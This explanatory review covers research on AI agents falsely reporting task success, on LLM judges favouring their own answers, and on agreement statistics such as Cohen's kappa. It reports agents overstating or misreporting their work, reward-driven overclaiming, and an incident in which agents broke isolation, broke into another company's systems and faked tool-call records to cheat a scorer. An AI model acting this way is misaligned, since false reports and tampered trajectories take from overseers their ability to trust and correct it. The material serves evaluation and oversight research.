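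Random sampling measures how common the problem is, but it yields few cases in which everyone agrees on what went wrong. To find more of those, the researchers searched separately for conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In others, it had misreported a number or test result, credited real work to the wrong file or version, or given an unproven explanation for a fault.

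Most of these agents had done real work. One merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the code skipped every block of database instructions that began with a comment, and all of them did. In both cases, a list of the agent's actions would have suggested that the task had succeeded.

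Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. Some long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. The recorded time included only the agent's responses and tool use, not the time users spent reading, testing and writing their replies. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these conversations, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. But the software was often still broken, which would have annoyed them whatever the agent had said. These figures cover only the problems that somebody noticed, so they don't measure the effects of false claims that users believed.

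Agents also overstate their results when they write up research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

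### Catching a false report from the record

Advani tested whether other models could detect false successes by reading the agent's trajectory. Five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) read 295 of the τ²-bench runs and said whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were. The highest AUROC for separating false successes from real ones, across all judges and prompts, was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, did not raise that figure.

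Advani argues that confident language misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs that ended with language suggesting completion as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure. Confident closing language can't be the only cause, because the judges still performed poorly when Advani removed the closing message. Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.58 to 0.64, GPT-4o and o3-mini improved by less than 0.08, Llama hardly changed and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. The judges also had trouble telling from the tool records whether the right changes had taken place.

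Advani reports an even lower AUROC on AppWorld, where the best judge reached 0.54. That result deserves less weight because the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the test contained only false successes and honest failures, so the right answer was always "no". A perfect judge that gave every run the same low score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

All five judges are also more than a year old. Newer models have done better, at least when they can compare specific claims with detailed records. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* gave GPT-6 Astra the developers' reports and the trajectories behind them, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those the researchers had identified, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When it was given a procedure specifying which kinds of discrepancy to look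 for, those figures rose to 87% and 91%. This is a different task from Advani's, so the improvement can't all come from the newer model. The researchers also acknowledge that the procedure may share some errors with the human labels.

Advani trained a small classifier on the words and word pairs in the trajectories, without any language model, and it also beat the judges. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. If a company had people check 10% of its runs, they would find 72% of the false successes if the classifier chose the runs, compared with 13% if the best judge chose them. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

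The classifier has learned how agents in a particular setting tend to write when they are wrong, and it does not check the database. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell below 0.70. Recovering most of the loss took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting.

### Failures and claims as denominators

A figure such as "82% of failures ended in a claim of success" does not mean that 82% of claims of success are false. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always reports success misreports 100% of its failures, but only 5% of its reports are false. A user deciding how far to trust a report of success needs the second percentage, which depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds.

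The studies that check the final state give enough data to calculate both numbers. For τ²-bench, the second number is based on the assumption that every successful run ended with a claim of success.

| Runs | Failures that the agent reported as successes | Claims of success that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, τ²-bench | 36% | 7% |
| Advani, selected AppWorld runs | 76% | 71% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | 82% | 26% |
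| Bai and colleagues, Codex | 71% | 22% |

The older agents on AppWorld failed most of their tasks, so most of their claims of success were false. The agents on τ²-bench succeeded in 82% of runs, so a customer who believed them would usually have been right. A shop might accept one false claim in 14 for questions about opening hours, but perhaps not for refunds.

The choice of denominator can reverse the apparent effect of a change. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six of their models, forbidding subagents in half of the runs and requiring them in the other half. A user would have been better off with subagents, which cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, out of 600 runs in each half. But among the incomplete reviews alone, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which suggests that delegation makes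 agents' reporting less honest.

Benchmarks can also inflate the numbers by selecting for failure. Smyth and colleagues say that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and that they developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, went further by adding obstacles such as error messages, decoy records and pages that display "Saved" when nothing has been saved. Among six browser agents, between 54% and 85% of the runs that the agent declared finished had failed. Because the researchers had altered the websites to make the tasks harder, nobody should expect the same rates on an ordinary shopping site.

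The objection applies less to the developers' reports, because those came from a random sample of sessions in which nobody was trying to make the agent fail. The sample has other biases, though. Its developers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs, and it may be missing sessions whose results they threw away. Long reports are also more likely to contain an error, and a single miscounted list is enough to make a report unfaithful. The share of unfaithful claims is lower than the share of unfaithful reports. The precision and recall figures for the detection methods imply that roughly one in five claims was unfaithful.

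### Loud and quiet failures

Defenders of self-reporting can also point out that agents admit many failures. On τ²-bench, honest failures outnumbered false successes, and in the telecom tasks they made up 79% of failures. Admissions were also reliable on AppWorld, where the agents in Advani's selection wrote "fail" in 454 runs and had failed in all of them.

Agents may be more likely to admit a failure when it is easy to see. One developer ran two models 160 times on four small browser tasks, such as logging in or deleting items until one was left, and checked the final state of the page after each run. The agents falsely reported success in 91 runs and never reported a failure. Five other runs reached the step limit. In a separate test, the developer wiped the browser session partway through the login task, which brought the login page back. One of the models, Mistral Small, then reported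 the problem in 18 of 20 runs. With four tasks and two models, the experiment can only illustrate the pattern. The developer also designed, ran and checked it alone, and warns that nobody else has run the code.

The larger studies are consistent with agents misreporting silent failures more often than visible ones. A refused request or a crashed page appears in the text the agent reads next, while a booking that never reached the database, or a file the agent forgot to open, produces no message. On AppWorld, agents misreported 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest, as one would expect if hard tasks more often go wrong in obvious ways. Advani instead attributes the difference to agents claiming completion on easy tasks after very little exploration.

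An evaluator can therefore accept an agent's admission of failure with little checking. A report that mentions no failure is much weaker evidence that the run succeeded, and it is weakest for ruling out failures that a person would also be likely to miss.

### Mistakes, habits and lies

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive someone. None of these studies measured what the models believed or intended. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim in a way that requires no judgement about intent, and there are several ways an agent can make a false report without intending to deceive anyone.

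When an agent wrongly reports success, its environment may have misled it. On some of the websites that Yin and colleagues altered, the server returned a success message without saving anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on one of these sites, received the false confirmation and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. It should have checked, but it had a reason to believe its report. The agents described earlier had an even better reason, because they saw a repair succeed briefly before an outside process restored the fault.

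An agent may also misread flawed work as the correct version it expects. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to sign off. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the flawed step in its correct, familiar form, and so found nothing wrong. It also reported that every step had a justification, when the flawed step had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a well-known argument and reconstructed it from memory.

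These explanations don't fit the agent that opened one proof and claimed to have read 240, because the list of files it had opened was in the text from which it wrote its report. Most people would call this a lie if a person did it, but for a language model, training is another possible explanation. Companies train agents by rewarding runs that a grader approves, and a grader who can't see all the work may prefer a report that sounds complete to one that admits a gap. The agent can then learn to write reports that sound complete, whether or not anything in it represents them as false. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders of this kind. OpenAI has since rewarded models for admitting that a task was impossible, but the GPT-5.6 models released afterwards were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

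Another possibility is that the training tasks were too easy. If a model always finished the work during training, reporting success only after doing the work would have earned the same reward as always reporting success. The difference would appear only later, on longer or more tedious tasks. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

An agent's intent doesn't matter to someone who only wants a correct success rate, since a false report adds one to the count whether or not it was deliberate. Intent matters more to anyone who uses the trajectory as a reference standard, because a trajectory can expose a false report only if the agent can't tamper with the software that records it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, broke into the systems of the AI company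 Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their trajectories and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

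## Whether a model favours its own answers when it is the judge

An evaluator who doesn't trust an agent's report of its own success can have a language model judge the work. The most convenient judge is often a fresh copy of the agent's own model, because the developer already has access to it and it may be the strongest model available. But that copy may rate work from its own model higher than equally good work from other models. This is called self-preference.

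Models acting as judges often prefer their own answers to those of other models, and researchers disagree about why. The judge may be biased, or its own answers may be better, as a strong model's often are. It may also judge badly on hard questions, and pick its own wrong answer as readily as it would pick another model's. Bias is a reason to use a different judge, but a preference for answers that really are better is not. If the problem is poor judgement, a different model of the same ability would make just as many mistakes.

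### Deserved self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare summaries of news articles, and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Other researchers began to call this behaviour narcissism. But a summary has no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether a model favours its own summaries because it wrote them or because they are better.

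Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this difficulty by using questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming whose answers a program could check. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The models that solved more problems picked their own answers more often, but they were also more accurate judges. On mathematics questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the study, was correct 97% of the time when it picked its own answer.

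When the same judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still picked its own in 86% of the mathematics comparisons and 73% of the general knowledge ones. In such comparisons, stronger models were generally more likely to pick their own answer.

The 97% and the 86% are compatible because a strong model makes few mistakes. Similarly, an agent that rarely fails can misreport most of its failures and still make few false claims. The 86% matters more to someone who uses a fresh copy to score an agent, because the scorer is supposed to catch failed runs.

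### A control for bad judgement

Even when a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one in 86% of comparisons, authorship may have little to do with it. The judge got every one of those questions wrong, and a model that misunderstands a problem may find the correct solution unconvincing, whoever wrote the wrong one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, begin by breaking the bias into parts. In the formulas below, accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the better one. Recognised merit is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better, and unearned credit is the same probability when it is worse. The judge therefore picks itself at this rate:

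accuracy × recognised merit + (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit

An unbiased judge would pick itself only as often as it deserved, so its rate would equal its accuracy. Subtracting accuracy from the actual rate gives the bias:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × (1 − recognised merit)

Suppose that accuracy is 0.6, recognised merit is 0.9 and unearned credit is 0.4. The bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10, because the judge picks its own answer 70% of the time and should pick it 60% of the time. Its two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. If recognised merit fell to about 0.73, they would cancel completely, and the judge would have zero bias despite being worse. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on unearned credit.

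Their control replaces the judge's own losing answer with another model's answer that lost to the same rival on the same question. If the judge in the example picks this substitute with probability 0.35, only 0.05 of its unearned credit of 0.40 is due to authorship. The judge would have given the other 0.35 to any model's wrong answer. Authorship then adds only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to the bias.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the experiments of four earlier studies, including those of Chen and Panickssery. This gave 54 combinations of a judge and a test. In 28, the judge still favoured its own worse answer by a statistically significant margin. In 21, it picked its own worse answer no more often than it picked the substitute. The table gives some examples.

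| Judge | Test | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54% | +20 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62% | +19 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65% | +23 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21% | −4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 33% | −5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 44% | +23 points |
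| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49% | −18 points |

These figures average the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts, so they aren't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' percentages.

The paper's abstract and conclusion describe its best-known number, 89.6%, in different ways. The number matches the simple average of the percentage falls in unearned credit after the control, across the 50 combinations that did not involve news summaries. A combination with a negative excess counts as a fall of more than 100%. The number therefore doesn't mean that bad judgement explains 89.6% of the votes judges cast for themselves. It also hides the difference between judges with no excess and judges with an excess of 20 points.

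The control also depends on the substitutes matching the quality of the answers they replace, and two answers can lose to the same rival and still differ in quality. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's own. That could explain part of the 18 points by which GPT-4 preferred the substitutes. Strong models also give few wrong answers to study, and Qwen2.5-72B's result in mathematics is based on 20 questions.

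Nearly all the judges date from 2023 and 2024, and many are small. Within the Qwen family, the excess tended to grow with size. On an instruction-following test, it was slightly negative for the three smallest models and rose to 5, 9 and 12 points for the larger ones. The many null results for small models are therefore weak evidence about the much stronger models that evaluators use today.

### Objective criteria and a ratio of 20

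*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria, which leave the judge less room for opinion, prevent self-preference. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged all twelve sets. One of the benchmarks was LiveCodeBench, from which the researchers took 177 programming problems with 5,685 software tests. The judge decided whether a program met the criterion set by each test, and running the program gave the correct verdict.

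Their overestimation ratio starts with the share of tests failed by the judge's own programs that the judge wrongly passed. It divides this by the average of the same share for models from other families (groups of related models from one company). A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1 on LiveCodeBench, and GPT-5's was about 20.

| Judge | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Other families' failed tests wrongly passed | Ratio | Accuracy over all verdicts |
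|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% | 1.8 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 22% | 1.7 | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were equally lenient towards their own failures. Their ratios differ so much because GPT-5 hardly ever passed other models' failures, which made the denominator of its ratio very small. If GPT-5 had wrongly passed 19% of other models' failed tests instead of 1.9%, it would have been a much worse judge, but its ratio would have been only 2. The gap in percentage points is a fairer comparison. It is 36 points for GPT-5 and 16 for Haiku, so GPT-5 still shows the stronger self-preference, but by less than the twelvefold difference between the ratios suggests.

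GPT-5 could have this ratio and still be 97% accurate as a judge because its own programs failed only 337 tests. It wrongly passed 128 of them. Out of about 68,000 verdicts in total, those errors barely affect its accuracy, but they would remove more than a third of the failures from any report in which GPT-5 scored itself.

A strong model's mistakes may be subtler than a weak model's, and so harder for any judge to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other capable model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as likely as GPT-OSS-120B's and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3 235B's. Each comparison uses between 209 and 247 tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but all three are well above 1. Test difficulty explains part of the original ratio, but much of it remains. The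 comparison doesn't fully control for subtlety, because one program can fail a test more obviously than another.

The evidence is weaker on IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions such as writing without commas. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the excess was statistically clear for only a few. GPT-5's ratio of 1.5 comes from seven errors on 32 failed criteria and could easily be due to chance.

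Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with more than 48,000 criteria written by people. Many of these criteria are matters of judgement, such as whether the reply has the right tone. No program can check them, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. They then measured how far each judge's score for each model departed from the reference, after removing the judge's general strictness or leniency. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. Five of the twelve judges scored themselves slightly too low.

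A shift of 10 points can change a ranking. By the reference standard, GPT-5 scored 71.2 and Gemma 3 4B scored 47.7. As a judge, Gemma 3 4B also underrated GPT-5 by 12.5 points. If it had been the only judge, the two models would have tied.

Self-preference isn't the whole reason for that tie. Six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, and as a judge Gemma 3 4B disagreed with the reference on 29% of all criteria. The reference is itself a vote of models, so some of GPT-5's extra 4.6 points may come from cases where GPT-5 was right about its own answer and the panel was wrong.

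### Eight recent models rank medical answers

Most of these judges are now old models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the medical platform OpenEvidence. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. All eight then ranked the eight answers from best to worst, without being told which model had written which and with the order shuffled each time.

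The main measure compares the rank a judge gives its own model's answer with the average rank the other seven judges give it. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight favoured their own. The average ranks in the table follow from the share of rival answers that each judge placed below its own.

| Model | Average rank from its own judge | Average rank from the other judges | Difference |
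|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Comparing how different judges rank the same answer separates self-preference from the quality of the answer. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99% of its rivals', and the other judges also put them near the top. The Qwen models usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still a little higher than the other judges did, a self-preference that a simple count of wins would miss.

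The differences are not fully comparable between models, though. The other judges gave Opus an average rank of 2.0, so it could move its own answers up by at most one position on average, and it moved them up by 0.97. That may reflect as strong a preference as a much larger difference for a model in the middle of the list.

Ranking also removes the effect of differences in strictness between judges. The judges both ranked the answers and marked them out of five, and GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. It still ranked them above 94% of its rivals' answers, which can happen when a judge marks everything harshly. From the marks alone, an evaluator would have concluded that Terra was biased against its own answers.

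But the comparison can't show which ranking is right. A model tends to write the kind of answer that it would rank highly, so it will tend to favour its own answers even if it can't identify them. Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol has information about a new treatment guideline that the other models lack. It will mention the guideline when it answers and reward it when it judges, correctly in both cases. If its information is wrong, it will still do both, and the ranks will be the same. Only a human reference standard could distinguish these cases, and Ansari and colleagues have not completed their planned review by physicians.

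Part of the gap also arises because a judge that moves its own answer up the list pushes the others down. When all the judges favour themselves, each model's answers therefore rank lower with the other judges than they otherwise would. If all eight favour themselves equally, this effect accounts for an eighth of the 1.22-position gap.

The result otherwise held up well. The average difference was 1.26 positions when the judges ranked 100 sets of answers without written criteria, and between 0.53 and 0.62 when they ranked simulated doctor-patient consultations.

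### Recognition, familiar wording and shared mistakes

A judge might favour its own answers because it recognises them. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of their judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the overestimation ratio was 1.9 for the judges' own answers that they recognised and 0.7 for those they did not. On IFEval, the ratios hardly differed. These results are only correlations, and a judge may instead identify an answer as its own because the answer looks right.

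*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a judge that an answer is its own changes the score it gives. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored the selections from 1 to 7. In one experiment, the researchers told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either its own or another language model's. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. Six of the ten judges both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's.

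By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues revealed the names of the models that had written the medical answers, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. A possible reason is that a model may not recognise a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol as its own, whereas the words "your own selection" are unambiguous. The tasks also differed, since the medical judges compared eight answers side by side and the story judges scored one selection at a time. Both studies show that a label can change a judge's scores, but the medical judges strongly favoured their own answers even without labels, so labels can't be the main cause of their self-preference.

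Familiar wording is another possible explanation. A text has low perplexity for a language model when the model assigns high probabilities to its words, as it usually does to those in its own writing. If judges simply favoured low-perplexity text, they should treat other models' text just as well when its perplexity is equally low. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing answers with similar perplexity. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the ratio was still 1.5 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, but it was 1.03 on HealthBench and slightly below 1 on IFEval. Familiarity may explain the small effects on HealthBench and IFEval, but it doesn't explain the one on LiveCodeBench.

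The story experiment removed differences in wording, because every model chose from the same sentences. Seven of the ten judges still scored their own selections higher when there were no labels. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score and adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They take this as evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference. Each model's selections were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify which of the ten had made them 51% of the time, so a judge should have found its own selections familiar.

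That argument applies to familiar content but has little bearing on familiar wording, which the experiment had removed. If wording were the cause of self-preference, we would expect the preference to disappear with it, as it did. An average near zero can also hide differences between judges. When the researchers let the effect vary between judges, it varied widely, with a typical spread of about half a point on the seven-point scale.

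A third possibility is that the judge repeats the mistake it made as the author, as when a fresh copy of the model misreads the online shop's cancellation rule again. It would then pass a faulty program even if it neither recognised the program as its own nor liked its style. This fits GPT-5's results on LiveCodeBench, where it was strict with other models' failures and lenient with its own.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated their control using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Across mathematics, knowledge and programming, eight of the eleven judges showed no excess preference for their own answers. The other three, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, were among the largest models tested and still showed an excess of between 8 and 13 points. A shared final answer can't fully explain the preference in these three, though two models can reach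 the same wrong answer by different reasoning.

An experiment could separate these causes by varying each one independently. It would use problems with known answers and collect wrong answers from the judge's model and from other models, including some that make the same mistake for the same reason. A separate model would rewrite every answer twice, once in the judge's usual style and once in a rival's, and people would check that the reasoning had not changed. The judge would see each version unlabelled, labelled as its own, or labelled as another model's.

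If a judge model favours its own answers because their wording is familiar, it will favour anything written in its style. If the cause is shared mistakes, it will accept the kinds of mistake it makes itself, in any style and under any label. If the cause is recognition, its preference will depend on which answers it identifies as its own, so a false label should be able to reverse it. On medical questions, physicians would also have to supply the reference standard.

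Chae and colleagues came closest to this design, because they varied the label separately from the true author. But their task, choosing story elements, has no right answer. They also paired selections that the judge had scored nearly equally without labels, which left true authorship little chance to make a difference in the labelled experiment.

### Remedies

Hiding authorship is an obvious and easy precaution. The story experiment shows why an evaluator should not tell a judge that it is reviewing its own work. Chae and colleagues saw a similar effect when the same ten models scored research proposals, where a label naming the judge as the author raised the overall score by 0.2 points out of ten. But hiding names can't be enough, because the medical judges were shown no names in the main experiment and still favoured their own answers.

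Rewording an answer also disguises its style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased whole answers. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to that study's reading-comprehension test and found that two of the three judges had no excess preference for their own answers, so for those two there was none for rewording to remove. Rewording can make an answer less recognisable and familiar to the judge, but a faithful paraphrase keeps any mistake in the reasoning, and an unfaithful one changes the work being scored.

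Having the judge reason at length before its verdict has produced mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to defend their wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, controlling for bad judgement, found that it reduced the excess for some judges and increased it for others. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 23 points to 10 on general knowledge, while Qwen2.5-14B's rose from −3 to 18 in mathematics. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction in self-preference when they increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval.

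Breaking the verdict into smaller decisions may help more. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models using pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good, to within a quarter of a point out of ten. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic ones for about 80% of pairs. Asking judges to compare the answers on one criterion at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. This requires only a change to the instructions, but most of the bias remains.

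A panel of judges from different families reduces the effect of each judge's preference for itself. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges, including GPT-5. On LiveCodeBench, the panel was 4.2 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failed tests as those of other families, compared with 20 times for GPT-5 alone. On IFEval, where there was less self-preference to remove, none of the reductions was statistically clear. A majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. On tests that every model had failed, the five judges wrongly passed the same programs more often than chance would predict. Using a different judge also doesn't remove errors unrelated to self-preference, such as the overconfidence that models showed about one another's patches.

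A panel can also stop each model from judging itself. In Ansari and colleagues' rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol comes fourth of the eight models when every judge is included, with an average rank of 4.3 against 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. Without the ranks that models gave themselves, Sol's average is 4.7 and Sonnet's is 4.5, so the two swap places. It may be safer to exclude all judges from the same company as the model being judged. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when judging GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's other model in the study, as when judging models from other companies.

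## How Cohen's kappa and related statistics measure agreement

Scorers that had no part in an agent's work can still disagree about whether a run succeeded. Observed agreement, the simplest measure of how well two scorers match, is the share of items to which both give the same label. For example, it was 91.5% between Advani's phrase search and the human annotators.

Observed agreement can be high even if neither rater has looked at the work. Suppose two raters each fail a random 5% of an agent's runs and pass the rest. The chance that both pass a given run is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the chance that both fail it is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so they will agree on about 90.5% of the runs. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, used the same figures to argue that a raw agreement percentage cannot be interpreted on its own.

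The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of the cases. If two reviewers each called 80% of the operations appropriate but chose them at random, they would agree on 68%. We therefore need to know the reviewers' approval rates to tell whether 82.5% is a good result.

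Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. Carletta points out that two people choosing at random will agree half the time if there are two equally common labels, but only a quarter of the time if there are four. Agreement of 70% is therefore harder to reach on a four-level rubric than on a pass-or-fail one.

### Kappa from a table of 100 runs

Here, two raters have separately passed or failed the same 100 runs of an agent.

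| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| A fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 25 = 75 runs, so observed agreement is 0.75.

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept their overall label rates but assigned labels independently of the run. Rater B would then pass 65% of any group of runs, including the 60 that A passed, so both would pass 0.65 × 60 = 39 runs. B would also fail 35% of the 40 runs that A failed, which makes 14. That is why the formula multiplies the raters' label rates:

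chance agreement = (0.60 × 0.65) + (0.40 × 0.35) = 0.39 + 0.14 = 0.53

The raters agreed on 75 runs, 22 more than chance predicts. The most they could have gained over chance was 47 runs, because 53 + 47 = 100. Cohen's kappa divides the actual gain by the largest possible one:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.22 / 0.47 ≈ 0.47

Counting disagreements gives the same answer. Chance would produce 47 disagreements and the raters had 25, so kappa is 1 − 25/47, or about 0.47. The raters avoided about 47% of the disagreements that chance would have produced. Chance agreement is a baseline, the amount of agreement that the raters' pass rates would produce by themselves, and using it doesn't imply that either rater was guessing.

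Kappa is 1 if the raters agree on every run, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. If A passes 50 of 100 runs and B passes the other 50, observed agreement is 0, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is −1. Strongly negative values usually have a simple cause, such as one rater using "1" for a pass and the other using it for a failure.

Two raters with different pass rates can't reach a kappa of 1. In the table, B passes five more runs than A, so they must disagree on at least five runs. With these pass rates, the highest possible kappa is (0.95 − 0.53) / 0.47, or about 0.89.

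Advani's sample was split equally between the search's two categories, so chance agreement is 0.5, however often the annotators used each label. Kappa is (0.915 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.83, assuming the annotators used only those two labels. If both scorers had given the same label to 95% of the runs, the same 91.5% agreement would have meant a kappa of only 0.11. Some statisticians see this sensitivity to prevalence (how common each label is) as a defect and prefer alternatives such as AC1.

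### Different definitions of chance

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published an earlier statistic of the same form as Cohen's kappa in 1954. Their statistic, S, treats all the available labels as equally likely. For pass or fail, this puts chance agreement at 0.5, so S for the 100 runs is also 0.5. But adding a label that nobody uses raises S. If the rubric also offered "unclear" and neither rater ever chose it, chance agreement would drop to a third and S would rise to 0.625, even though every verdict stayed the same.

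Scott (1955), in *Reliability of Content Analysis*, instead estimated chance agreement from the labels the raters actually used. Scott's statistic, pi, pools both raters' labels. In the 100-run table, 125 of the 200 labels are passes, so pi calculates chance agreement as if each rater passed 62.5% of runs. Jacob Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, uses each rater's own pass rate. Krippendorff's alpha, from 1970, pools the labels as pi does but makes a small correction for sample size.

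| Statistic | Definition of chance | Chance agreement in the 100-run table | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | All labels are equally likely | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Scott's pi | Both raters share the pooled label rates | 0.531 | 0.467 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater keeps their own label rates | 0.530 | 0.468 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two different labels drawn at random from the pool | 0.529 | 0.469 |

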